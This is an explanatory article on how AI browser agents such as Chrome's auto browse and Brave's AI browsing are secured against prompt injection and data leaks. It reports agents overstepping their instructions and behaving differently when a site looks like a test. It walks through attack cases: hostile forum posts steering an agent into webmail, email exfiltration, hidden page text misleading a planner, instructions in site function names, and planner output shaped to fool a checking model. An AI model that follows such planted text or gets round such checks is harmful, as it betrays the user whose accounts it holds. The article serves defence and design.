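# Security and Privacy Designs for AI Browsers: What They Share and How They Hold Up Under Attack

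## What an AI browser can do and what needs protecting

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, in which a language model can read pages and act on them for the user. The user types a request, such as booking the cheapest morning train to Leeds on Friday, and the software opens the sites, reads the timetables, fills in the forms and presses the buttons. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers built for this purpose. Google, Microsoft and Brave have added these abilities to their existing browsers, and Anthropic offers an extension, Claude in Chrome.

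An AI browser acts through an agent, which is the language model together with the code that lets it read pages, click, type and navigate. A person using an ordinary browser looks at the page and decides what to do next, but in an AI browser the model often decides, inside the user's mail, bank and work accounts, after reading pages that strangers wrote. Most of the security problems come from that combination. There is also a less obvious privacy problem, because the model usually runs on a company's servers and page content has to be sent there.

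### The agent's working cycle

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that quite different web agents share. At each step, the agent collects the content of the current page and sends it to the model with the user's original request. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent's code carries out the instruction, the page changes, and the agent repeats the process with the new page until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

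The page can reach the model as text drawn from the page's markup, as an accessibility tree (the simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers) or as a screenshot, and some agents combine these. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains how the model's output becomes a click. When the model works from text, the agent's code attaches an identifier to every element on the page, and the model names the one to click. When the model works from a screenshot, it gives a position on the screen. In both cases the model produces only a short piece of text, and ordinary software turns it into a click. A browser maker can put a rule between those two steps.

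When the agent clicks, the browser sends the user's cookies, the small pieces of data by which a site recognises someone who has already logged in. A transfer made by the agent therefore looks to the bank much like one made by the account holder. The number of accounts the agent can reach this way depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent in a browser extension works in the user's everyday browser and inherits every open session there. Other agents start a fresh browser on the same computer, with no logins but still with access to the user's files. An agent on a remote machine starts with neither, but the user can give up much of this isolation by logging in to a site during the task, and some products keep that login for the next session.

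### Origins, the same-origin policy and site isolation

Browsers have always had to run code from sites that have no reason to trust each other. They separate these sites by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), an internet standard, defines an origin as the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Two pages on example.com with different paths share an origin, but the http and https versions of example.com have different origins, as do example.com and www.example.com.

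The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing content from another. Suppose a user has a hostile page open in one tab and a bank's page in the next. The hostile page can run any script in its own tab, but the browser will not let that script read the user's balance or the bank's cookies. Even if the hostile page embeds the bank's page in a frame, neither page can read the other's content unless both are set up to allow it.

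The policy restricts reading more than sending, and this difference matters a good deal for agents. Barth notes that browsers generally forbid reading from another origin but permit sending to one, since blocking all sending would also block ordinary links. The hostile page could therefore send the user's balance anywhere if it could read it, so the balance is protected almost entirely by the rule against reading.

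Code that enforces a rule can have bugs, so Google's Chrome has a second barrier, described in Chromium's *Site Isolation* documentation. Chrome puts pages from different sites into separate operating-system processes and runs each process in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. Chrome also withholds most sensitive data from processes that belong to other sites. The engineers assumed that determined attackers would get in somewhere. Across five successive releases, they counted between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable bugs per release in the components that handle pages. The barrier is slightly coarser than the policy it backs up, because a "site" here means the scheme and the registered domain. Two subdomains of example.com are separate origins but may share a process.

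### Why the policy does not cover an agent

These rules govern scripts, and an agent is not a script from either page. Suppose the user asks the agent for help with the same two tabs. The agent reads the bank page and then types into a form on the hostile page, both of which the user could also do. No script has crossed from one origin to the other, so no rule blocks the transfer, but the agent's model may have passed the bank balance to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products at the University of Washington and conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that where an agent has this kind of access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to being misled.

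Even a single tab can mix content from many sources. Iqbal cites measurements that third parties appear on 92% of web pages, and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. The browser records which frame an advertisement came from, but that information is lost once the agent's code flattens the page into one text or image. Nothing then separates the advertisement from the shop's own checkout button. Two other protections also fail. Sites block injected code by stripping markup from what visitors post, but an instruction in plain English has no markup to strip. Browsers allow some actions, such as opening pop-ups, only after a click, on the assumption that a person made it, but an agent can click too.

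Computer security calls a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

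Hardy argued that every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Hardy's remedy was to replace bare file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that a user could never point the compiler at a file the user had no right to touch. An AI browser has the compiler's problem in a worse form, because the agent carries the user's authority everywhere and any page it reads can contain text suggesting how to use that authority.

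### Prompt injection

Attackers can make an AI browser a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text or images in a page, email or file for instructions and acts against the user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or to the agent, only a place to leave text where the agent will read it, such as a product review or a calendar invitation. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to persuade a model to break its maker's rules. Unlike prompt injection, which harms the user, jailbreaking mostly damages the maker's reputation.

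Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison creates false confidence. SQL injection can be prevented because a programmer can send the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database will then never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text that contains both the user's request and the stranger's comment. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside page content, or mark that content as data. Both measures help, but neither enforces a separation between instructions and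 data. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but a developer who builds on a language model has to plan for it to be confused at some point.

### The three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through a misled agent only when three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", hold together: hostile content reaches the model, the model can read private data, and there is a way to send data out.

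An AI browser agent that can read and send email can leak private messages. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the morning's messages, which include a note from the landlord with the new door code, an invoice, and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message contains text that the model treats as an instruction to pass on the rest of the inbox. Because the agent can send mail, it forwards the other messages, including the one with the door code.

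The leak requires hostile content, private data and a way to send that data out, so removing any one of them prevents it. If the agent summarises only messages from people in the user's address book, the stranger's text never reaches the model, unless a friend's account is compromised or a friend forwards the hostile text. If the agent opens the stranger's message without access to the rest of the mailbox, the model may follow the text's instructions completely, but it can leak only what the stranger wrote. If the agent can read the whole inbox but only show a summary on the user's screen, the summary may be garbled, but the door code isn't sent to anyone.

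It is hard to stop an agent from sending data out. Willison notes that any web request can carry data, including a request to load an image, and so can a link that the agent displays for the user to click. A safe summary therefore has no remote images or live links. A browser is close to the worst case on all three counts, since open web pages supply the hostile content, the user's logins supply the private data, and every page visit sends a message to a server. Removing any of the three entirely would remove much of the product, so a designer who wants to keep the product has to limit them instead.

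An attacker can also do harm without stealing data, by making the agent delete files, post a message or buy something. This takes only hostile content and an agent with the power to act, not access to private data or a way to send it out. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

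The obvious response is to give the agent fewer tools. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access that its present task needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of eight design principles; Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the page for a university security course. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that is booking a train needs the rail company's site and a means of payment, but not the mailbox. Without access to the mailbox, the agent cannot open it even if an advertisement on the rail site contains instructions to do so.

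Two more of the eight principles bear directly on agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this exposes mistakes, because users soon complain when something they need is refused, whereas only an attacker notices a gap in a list of forbidden things. "Complete mediation" means checking every access every time, which is awkward for an agent that may take fifty steps after the user approved the first. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) sketch how such principles could apply to agents. One long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task it starts a temporary agent, gives it the minimum of data, and discards it afterwards, along with any hostile instruction it has picked up.

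Chrome's sandbox keeps a hijacked page away from the user's files and devices. A similar sandbox around an agent would make the laptop safer but would not protect the user's mailbox, which the agent can reach through the network connection it needs for its work. The missing property is what Saltzer and Schroeder called "confinement", which lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Barth reported in 2011 that some browser makers had experimented with tracking tainted data and preventing its escape, and had found both hard to implement. Information-flow control, which labels data by source and permitted readers, is the current attempt at confinement.

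### Security, privacy and privacy by design

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also distinguishes security from privacy, which product announcements often conflate. Security refers to the mechanisms that control who may use or modify a computer and the information in it. Privacy is a person's ability to decide "whether, when, and to whom" information is released. For an AI browser, security concerns who can misuse the agent, while privacy concerns who receives the data, even when there is no attack.

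A design can do well on security and badly on privacy, or the reverse. Suppose a user opens a page of blood-test results and asks for an explanation. The agent sends the page to the vendor's servers, and the model explains it correctly. No attacker is involved, but the vendor now holds the results, and its settings and policies determine what it does with them. A model running entirely on the user's computer would avoid that disclosure, but instructions on a hostile page could still cause it to empty the user's shopping account.

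Privacy by design means building a system to limit the collection, sharing and storage of personal data by default. Cavoukian set out seven principles for it in *Privacy by Design*, as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The strictest is that a person who does nothing should keep their privacy intact. This principle includes data minimisation, which means collecting as little identifiable information as possible. Cavoukian also holds that privacy need not reduce functionality. That is harder to believe of an agent, since a model cannot summarise a page it has not received.

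Article 25 of the GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) turned the idea into a legal duty by requiring organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount of data they collect, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, explains in *Data protection by design & by default* (2026) that users should have to act only if they want to allow more processing. The four criteria apply fairly easily to an AI browser. They cover whether the agent sends the open tab or all of them, whether the vendor also trains models on what it receives, when it deletes the pages, and which of its staff can read them until then.

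### Deterministic and model-based checks

Any protection must at some point check whether a step may go ahead. A deterministic check is a rule enforced by ordinary code, which page content cannot override. Such a rule might let the agent type only into the rail company's site during this task. A model-based check is a trained model's judgement, such as whether the next click fits the user's request. It can be wrong, and an attacker can mislead it. Instructing the acting model to ignore suspicious text is weaker still. Google, in its advice to developers, calls such instructions "soft constraints" and recommends setting hard limits outside the model.

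Model-based checks are still useful, because a rule in code cannot take account of what the user meant and can act only on distinctions that someone has given it. Barth's example is a university that hosts every student's page under one origin, where a rule based on origins cannot tell one student from another. Similarly, a rule that allows a shop's site also allows the reviews that strangers post there. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, therefore argue for combining rules in code with model-based checks, and Google describes its defences for Chrome as a mixture of "deterministic and probabilistic".

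The two kinds also fail differently, and published figures on this easily mislead. Vendors and researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. Willison criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Some arithmetic supports his complaint. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Posting comments on a web page costs almost nothing, and thousands of agents may read a single comment.

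Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Repeating a failed attack word for word may keep failing, while an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, should succeed more often than predicted. A sound deterministic rule, by contrast, gives the same answer to the thousandth attempt as to the first, until someone finds a bug in it or a case its author forgot.

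An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had and whether the attacker could see the results and revise. The test conditions matter too, especially which version of the product the testers used, which protections were on, and what they counted as success. Shapira and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% for several kinds of harm, against agents available in 2025. Iqbal reports that 73.1% of attacks got through a conventional planner (the part of an agent that chooses its steps) and 12.8% through a stricter one. But an attack that got through the stricter planner had at most produced a request for the user's consent, which the user could still refuse.

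## Google Chrome: a second model and a limited set of sites

Google launched auto browse, Chrome's agent, in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) mentions testers who had used it to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms. Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (2026) reported that auto browse had reached paying subscribers in India by October, on Android as well as desktop.

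A few weeks before the launch, Parker (2025) presented the security design on behalf of Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, and illustrated it with the purchase of a T-shirt. Suppose a user asks for a plain blue one in medium for less than £20.

### The planner and the critic

The planning model, a version of Gemini, reads the shop's pages and proposes each step, such as adding a shirt to the cart. Those pages include customer reviews, which anyone can write, so Parker treats the model as a component that an attacker may at some point control. Google uses two measures to make this harder, though neither is guaranteed to prevent it. It trains Gemini on known attacks, and it uses "spotlighting", a group of techniques that steer the model towards the user's instructions and away from any on a page.

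Before Chrome carries out a step, a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic compares it with the user's request and approves or rejects it. Brave also has a checking model. Chrome's critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page itself, so instructions in a hostile review cannot reach it directly. Parker argues that the critic has less context than the planner but also a simpler task.

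If a review causes the planner to propose cancelling last week's delivery, the critic only has to check whether that step is part of buying a T-shirt. Since it isn't, the critic rejects the step and sends feedback to the planner, which tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return the task to the user.

### Agent Origin Sets

The critic checks each action individually, and Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can act. In the published design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent can only read content from read-only origins, but it can also click and type on read-writable ones. Parker mentions a user who collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. The user's mailbox would be on neither list, so the browser would not send its contents to the model.

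An agent with access to *n* logged-in sites could carry data from any of them to any other, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) possible routes for a leak, or 380 for 20 sites. If the agent can read *r* origins and act on *w* of those, the number falls to *w*(*r* − 1). The recipe task has two readable origins, one of them writable, so the only route is the one the user asked for, from the recipe site to the supermarket.

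The planner cannot extend the lists on its own. When it proposes a new origin, a gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the task before Chrome adds it and opens the page. This function is a variant of the critic and likewise has no access to web content. Chrome applies the same test when a page tries to move the agent to another site. The planner can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared.

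The lists also apply within a page. If the T-shirt shop shows a banner advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin, the user sees the banner but the model does not. Chrome uses the frame information that other agents discard when they flatten a page into one text. Hiding frames does not keep the reviews from the model, because the shop serves them from its own origin. Researchers have found that browsers also attribute much other third-party content to the host site.

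### Addresses, approvals and passwords

Any web request can carry data, so a hijacked planner could leak the user's postcode by adding it to the end of a link. To prevent this, Chrome uses a deterministic check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. A new address containing the postcode should fail this check, although Parker does not explain how Chrome decides which addresses count as known. In principle, the planner could still leak data very slowly through its choice of page, since choosing one of 1,024 known pages conveys 10 bits, or about three digits.

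The code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains further fixed reasons for refusing to act on an address. These include a raw IP address instead of a host name, a domain that imitates another, and a warning from Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites.

Chrome asks for the user's approval before the agent opens a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in to a site through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words. In the T-shirt example, it stops at the payment page and offers the user a button to take over. The agent may not always pause when it should, because no list can name every consequential button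 on the web. A classifier has to recognise them, and Google is still working on the edge cases.

Approvals also depend on people reading them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that users who must approve everything will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Chrome asks only at certain moments, which should help. Willison was also nervous about asking selectively, because attackers look for harmful actions that a risk score rates as safe.

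Another classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works on it, and blocks any action based on content it judges to be a deliberate attack. Parker accepts that it will miss some attacks. The user can also watch a log of the agent's steps and stop the task at any time.

The layers divide as follows.

| Layer | What decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and training on known attacks | The planning model | Model-based |
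| User Alignment Critic | A second Gemini model | Model-based |
| Admitting a new origin | A variant of the critic | Model-based |
| Keeping the agent to admitted origins | Browser code | Deterministic |
| Restricting addresses the model writes | Browser code | Deterministic |
| Withholding stored passwords | Browser code | Deterministic |
| Approval before sensitive sites | A fixed list, then the user | Deterministic trigger |
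| Approval before sign-in | Browser code, then the user | Deterministic trigger |
| Approval before payments and messages | A classifier, then the user | Model-based trigger |
| Page classifier | A trained model | Model-based |

Agent Origin Sets take up two rows because browser code enforces the lists but a model selects the sites on them. If the gating function wrongly admits a site, the code will let the agent use it.

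Google tests these defenses with automated systems that start from attacks security researchers wrote and use language models to produce variations. The tests concentrate on social media posts and advertisements, which reach many people, and on attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as unauthorized payments and stolen credentials. Engineers then measure how each change to Chrome affects the attack success rate, though Parker doesn't report the rate.

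Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment with thousands of simulated websites. When the agent opens what looks like YouTube's real address, a proxy serves an imitation of the site. The address looks real because a model may behave differently when a site looks like a test. At any point in a task, the engineers can plant an attack in text, an image, an accessibility label or the functions a site offers to agents.

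Google also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. That is much less than the $250,000 it offers for a full chain of exploits against Chrome, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

### What Chrome has shipped

Parker writes that the first version of auto browse tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before refining them. In the recipe task, both sites would be on that list, so the formula gives two routes for a leak instead of one. The extra route runs from the supermarket to the recipe site, where a hijacked agent could copy the user's home address into a comment form.

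The public code fits this account. In a version from January 2026, Chromium (2025) keeps one general set of origins that the agent may open during a task. The agent can move freely within an origin. The code checks any other destination against a fixed block list and a fixed allow list, and runs a further check if the destination is on neither. Sensitive sites need the user's approval even when they are in the general set, but Chrome remembers an approval to avoid asking twice.

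It is less clear how strictly Chrome applies the further check. In the default settings of Chromium (2025), origin gating and approvals for sensitive sites are on, but the confirmation of new origins is off. Comments in the code describe a trial mode in which Chrome queries the server about a new origin but only logs the response. Engineers could use this mode to count how many ordinary tasks the gate would interrupt before they enforced it. A setting that hides frames from other sites in screenshots is part of a screenshot method that is also off by default. Google can change such settings remotely, so a particular user's settings may differ from the defaults.

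Google's later announcements leave the question open. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August post for corporate customers, repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but mentions no separate read-only list. It says that Chrome's history now marks background pages the agent opened, and that companies can now apply their data rules to the agent, so that it cannot export a file the employee has no right to export. These rules matter more now that Google has opened auto browse to eligible business users in the United States, for jobs such as creating a sales record from a document.

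### Where the checks can fail

Berschadski's claim that the critic instantly vetoes the action if an attack tries to hijack the agent is also too strong, because the critic cannot see the page. It can catch an action that departs from the request, but not one that appears to fit the request and is based on false information about the page. For example, a seller's hidden text might lead the planner to treat a £19 shirt as the only blue one left in medium, when there is another for £9 further down. If the planner then proposes adding the £19 shirt to the cart, the critic has no grounds for a veto, because the shirt is blue, medium and under £20.

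The loss could be larger than ten pounds if the user asks the agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The agent takes the account number from a page or an email that the critic has not read. Paying the bill matches the user's request, so the critic may approve a payment to the wrong account.

A hijacked planner may also be able to influence the critic through the metadata that describes the action. Parker says only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", and does not list what the metadata contains. If it includes anything the planner wrote, such as its reason for the step, that text could carry hostile instructions. An attacker has little room to influence the critic if browser code assembles the metadata from the type of action and the address of the site. But the critic cannot judge whether an email is appropriate without reading text that the planner wrote.

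Willison proposed that developers treat the output of any model that has read untrusted text as untrusted too, unless code can verify it, for example by checking that it is one choice from a fixed list. Action descriptions may also break this rule in another way. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that Chrome's guidance warns developers that attackers can hide instructions in the names and descriptions of the functions a site offers to agents. If Chrome passes such a name to the critic, the site's instructions can reach the critic without the planner writing them.

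Several acceptable steps can also add up to a harmful result. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a checker for a separate Gemini agent, which runs in the cloud and not in the user's Chrome. That checker compares the proposed action with the user's request and the steps taken so far. Parker does not say that Chrome's critic considers earlier steps. The feedback after a rejection is another weakness, because it lets a hijacked planner try again with more information.

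Agent Origin Sets do not prevent harm on a site that the task needs. The agent needs write access to a shop to fill the cart, and that access also lets it cancel other orders, post a review or change the delivery address. The critic should reject the first two, but a new delivery address could easily be part of a purchase, so the user may have to notice the change when Chrome stops at the payment page.

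At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks that made Chrome's agent delete a user's Amazon cloud servers. The critic and the approval step should both have prevented this, and SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) does not explain how the attacks got past them.

Chrome still did best of the five products Zenity tested. The researchers could not make its agent interfere with local files, and they found only one way to send it to a malicious address. According to SC Media, Google was also the only one of the five vendors to fix every flaw Zenity reported. Chrome's limits seem to have made some attacks much harder, but an attacker could still do serious damage inside an account the agent could use.

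An ordinary browser bug can bypass all of these defenses. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* describes one that allowed a malicious extension to take over Chrome's Gemini panel. Without misleading a model, the extension could switch on the camera and microphone, read local files and take screenshots of other sites. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported the bug in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January, shortly before auto browse launched.

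### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Parker says two earlier designs partly inspired the critic. The older one is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It splits an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes work between them.

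Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as variable 2 and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains hostile instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only produce a bad summary.

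A bad summary can still do harm if it leads the user to copy private data somewhere. Willison also worried that a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model, and called the solution "pretty bad".

The pattern also has a gap in how it handles data. Willison illustrates it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the meeting notes, so hostile text in the notes cannot add a step. But the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in those notes, and the hostile text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

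CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap with information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels deterministically. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such a policy can refuse to email a confidential document to an unauthorised address, even when the quarantined model supplied the address.

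Chrome borrows the idea of a trusted model that web content cannot reach, and uses it for the critic and the gating function but not for planning. Its planner both reads untrusted pages and proposes actions, a combination that Willison's pattern rules out. The critic can only veto the proposed actions.

Parker also describes nothing like CaMeL's labels. Once the supermarket's site is writable, the agent may type anything it has read into the site's forms, whether from the recipe or from a private document the user shared. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email has the same limit. CaMeL, by contrast, can check where a message's contents came from.

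The stricter designs would be hard to use in a browser. CaMeL's planner writes its program before any untrusted data is read, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* acknowledges that the dual-model pattern cannot handle tasks in which that data determines the steps. Shopping is often such a task, since one site may ask for the size before it shows the price, another may ask for a postcode first, and a third may have sold out of medium. Chrome's planner can handle these differences because it looks at each page before it chooses the next step. That flexibility also means that when the agent pays an electricity bill, the user may be the only one who checks the account number.

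## Brave: a separate profile for the agent

Chrome's agent works inside the user's accounts, and Google uses checks to limit what it does there. Brave, which is also built on Chromium, starts the agent outside those accounts. When the user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a separate browser profile for the agent, with its own cookies, logins, caches and other site data. The agent's profile and the user's ordinary profile share none of this data. Because many people stay logged in to their bank and email, Brave uses this separation to limit the harm if its other defences fail and a page takes control of the model.

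### A webmail login in each profile

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the lowest price for certain headphones. The agent reads a forum thread where a stranger has posted hostile text, which misleads it into trying to open the user's webmail.

An agent running in the user's ordinary profile can read and forward the user's email, because the browser sends the cookie from the last login and the mail server opens the inbox. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw in Perplexity's Comet that exposed private accounts in this way.

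The separate profile has no such cookie, so the mail server returns its login page. The model is misled as before, but the agent cannot read the mail. Access to private data is one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, and the profile removes most of that access. Browser code enforces the separation, so neither a model nor the user has to judge whether opening a mailbox fits the task. Chrome's lists of origins might also have kept the agent out of the mailbox, but a model decides which sites go on them.

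A hijacked agent can still do some harm without a login. It could return a false price comparison that sends the user to a fraudulent shop. The user's request may also be private, such as a comparison of fertility clinics, and the agent could pass it to another site. Brave's help page suggests turning on the assistant's memory so that the agent can refer to the user's preferences and past research. The agent can then reach that information, though not the user's cookies.

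### After the user logs in

The drawback of the design is that the agent cannot use the accounts the user is already logged in to. Most of the tasks Brave suggests, such as comparing prices, looking for discount codes and checking facts, don't need an account. Filling a shopping cart is more awkward, because the cart is in the agent's profile and the user has to log in or check out as a guest there to pay.

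Once the user logs in to an account in the agent's profile, the separate profile no longer protects that account. Suppose the user logs in to webmail there so the agent can collect the month's invoices. According to Brave, the profile and its data remain after the window closes, so the login can outlast the task. If the user has the agent look for headphones again the following week, the hostile forum post can lead it into the inbox, just as it could in the ordinary profile. The user can prevent this by logging out, clearing the data or deleting the profile, but has to remember to do so.

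The risk grows with every login saved in the agent's profile. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each site as a separate trust zone with its own private data. Logins for webmail, a bank and a supermarket create six possible routes for carrying data from one account to another, and a fourth login makes twelve. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users of Anthropic's agent to set up a browser profile with only the accounts the task requires. A new Brave agent profile meets that standard, but it may not after a few months of use.

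### The checking model

Brave also uses a second model, called the alignment checker, to compare the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. The checker receives the system prompt (Brave's standing instructions), the user's request and the acting model's response. Like Chrome's critic, it does not receive the page directly.

However, the acting model has read the page, and Brave warns that hostile content can shape its output into an attack on the checker, which reads that output. In the headphones example, the forum post would have to make the acting model both propose opening the mailbox and write a response that gets the checker to approve it, which is harder than misleading one model.

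Anthropic has reduced this risk in Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Ordinary code removes the files and web pages the agent has read, as well as the agent's commentary, so the agent can't argue that a dangerous step is safe. But the checker then can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, for example, it may have looked up the job's number or invented it.

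Anthropic found that including the removed text made the checker worse at catching actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. Even without that text, it missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

When Brave's checker flags a problem, the browser warns the user and requires explicit permission to continue. Chrome instead lets its planner try something else first. Brave's method alerts the user sooner, but it also lets the user override a correct warning.

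### Blocked pages, open tabs and saved memories

Some of Brave's other limits are fixed rules. The agent cannot open the browser's internal pages, such as its settings, where a hijacked agent might weaken other protections. It also cannot open the extension store, pages without HTTPS (the encryption that stops others on the network from altering a page) or sites that Safe Browsing has flagged. These rules do not protect the agent from malicious instructions in a comment on a reputable site.

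The agent works in an open tab, in a window styled differently from the ordinary one, and the user can pause it at any time. These measures only help if the user notices that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from deliberately compromised agents. Only 8.6% of them noticed an attack.

Brave also keeps logs of each session, which the user can delete but the agent cannot. A hijacked agent therefore can't erase the record of what it did, although the logs can't reverse actions such as sending an email. The user sees each memory the assistant proposes to save and can undo it. This is meant to stop hostile text from persisting as a stored "preference" that misleads the agent in later tasks, but it depends on the user recognising that the memory is false.

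### Release history

Brave first offered AI browsing in December 2025 in Nightly, its test build, as Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported. By 5 May 2026, Brave had extended it to all release channels, including the one most people use, but it was still an early test that users had to turn on through a flag (a switch in the experimental settings). In October, Clubic's *Brave vend son index aux IA* still described it as a test. Releasebot's *Brave Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notes from late October to 2 December, mentions no change to that status.

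In August, *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, 2026) reported a trial in Nightly that lets Leo, Brave's assistant, interact with websites directly instead of navigating their pages. If Leo does this by calling a site's functions, the user may have less to watch in the open tab.

A November update for Android fixed a flaw that, according to Releasebot, let a compromised part of Leo's conversation window approve the assistant's requests to use tools without any action by the user. Brave's help page lists AI browsing as desktop only, so the flaw concerns the wider assistant. Still, reading approval requests carefully doesn't protect users if other code can approve them.

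### The dispute over approvals

Brave asks the user only about actions that its checker flags as risky, rather than requiring approval for each site. It argues that repeated prompts with little context train people to ignore warnings, but it may reconsider site approvals after hearing from users and researchers. Microsoft's Edge and Claude in Chrome use site approvals, although the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that Claude's extension skips its own site check when an automated check has approved the action.

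Older research partly supports Brave. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar. But it also cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

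Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approvals for agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

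Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, because they were the same from start to finish.

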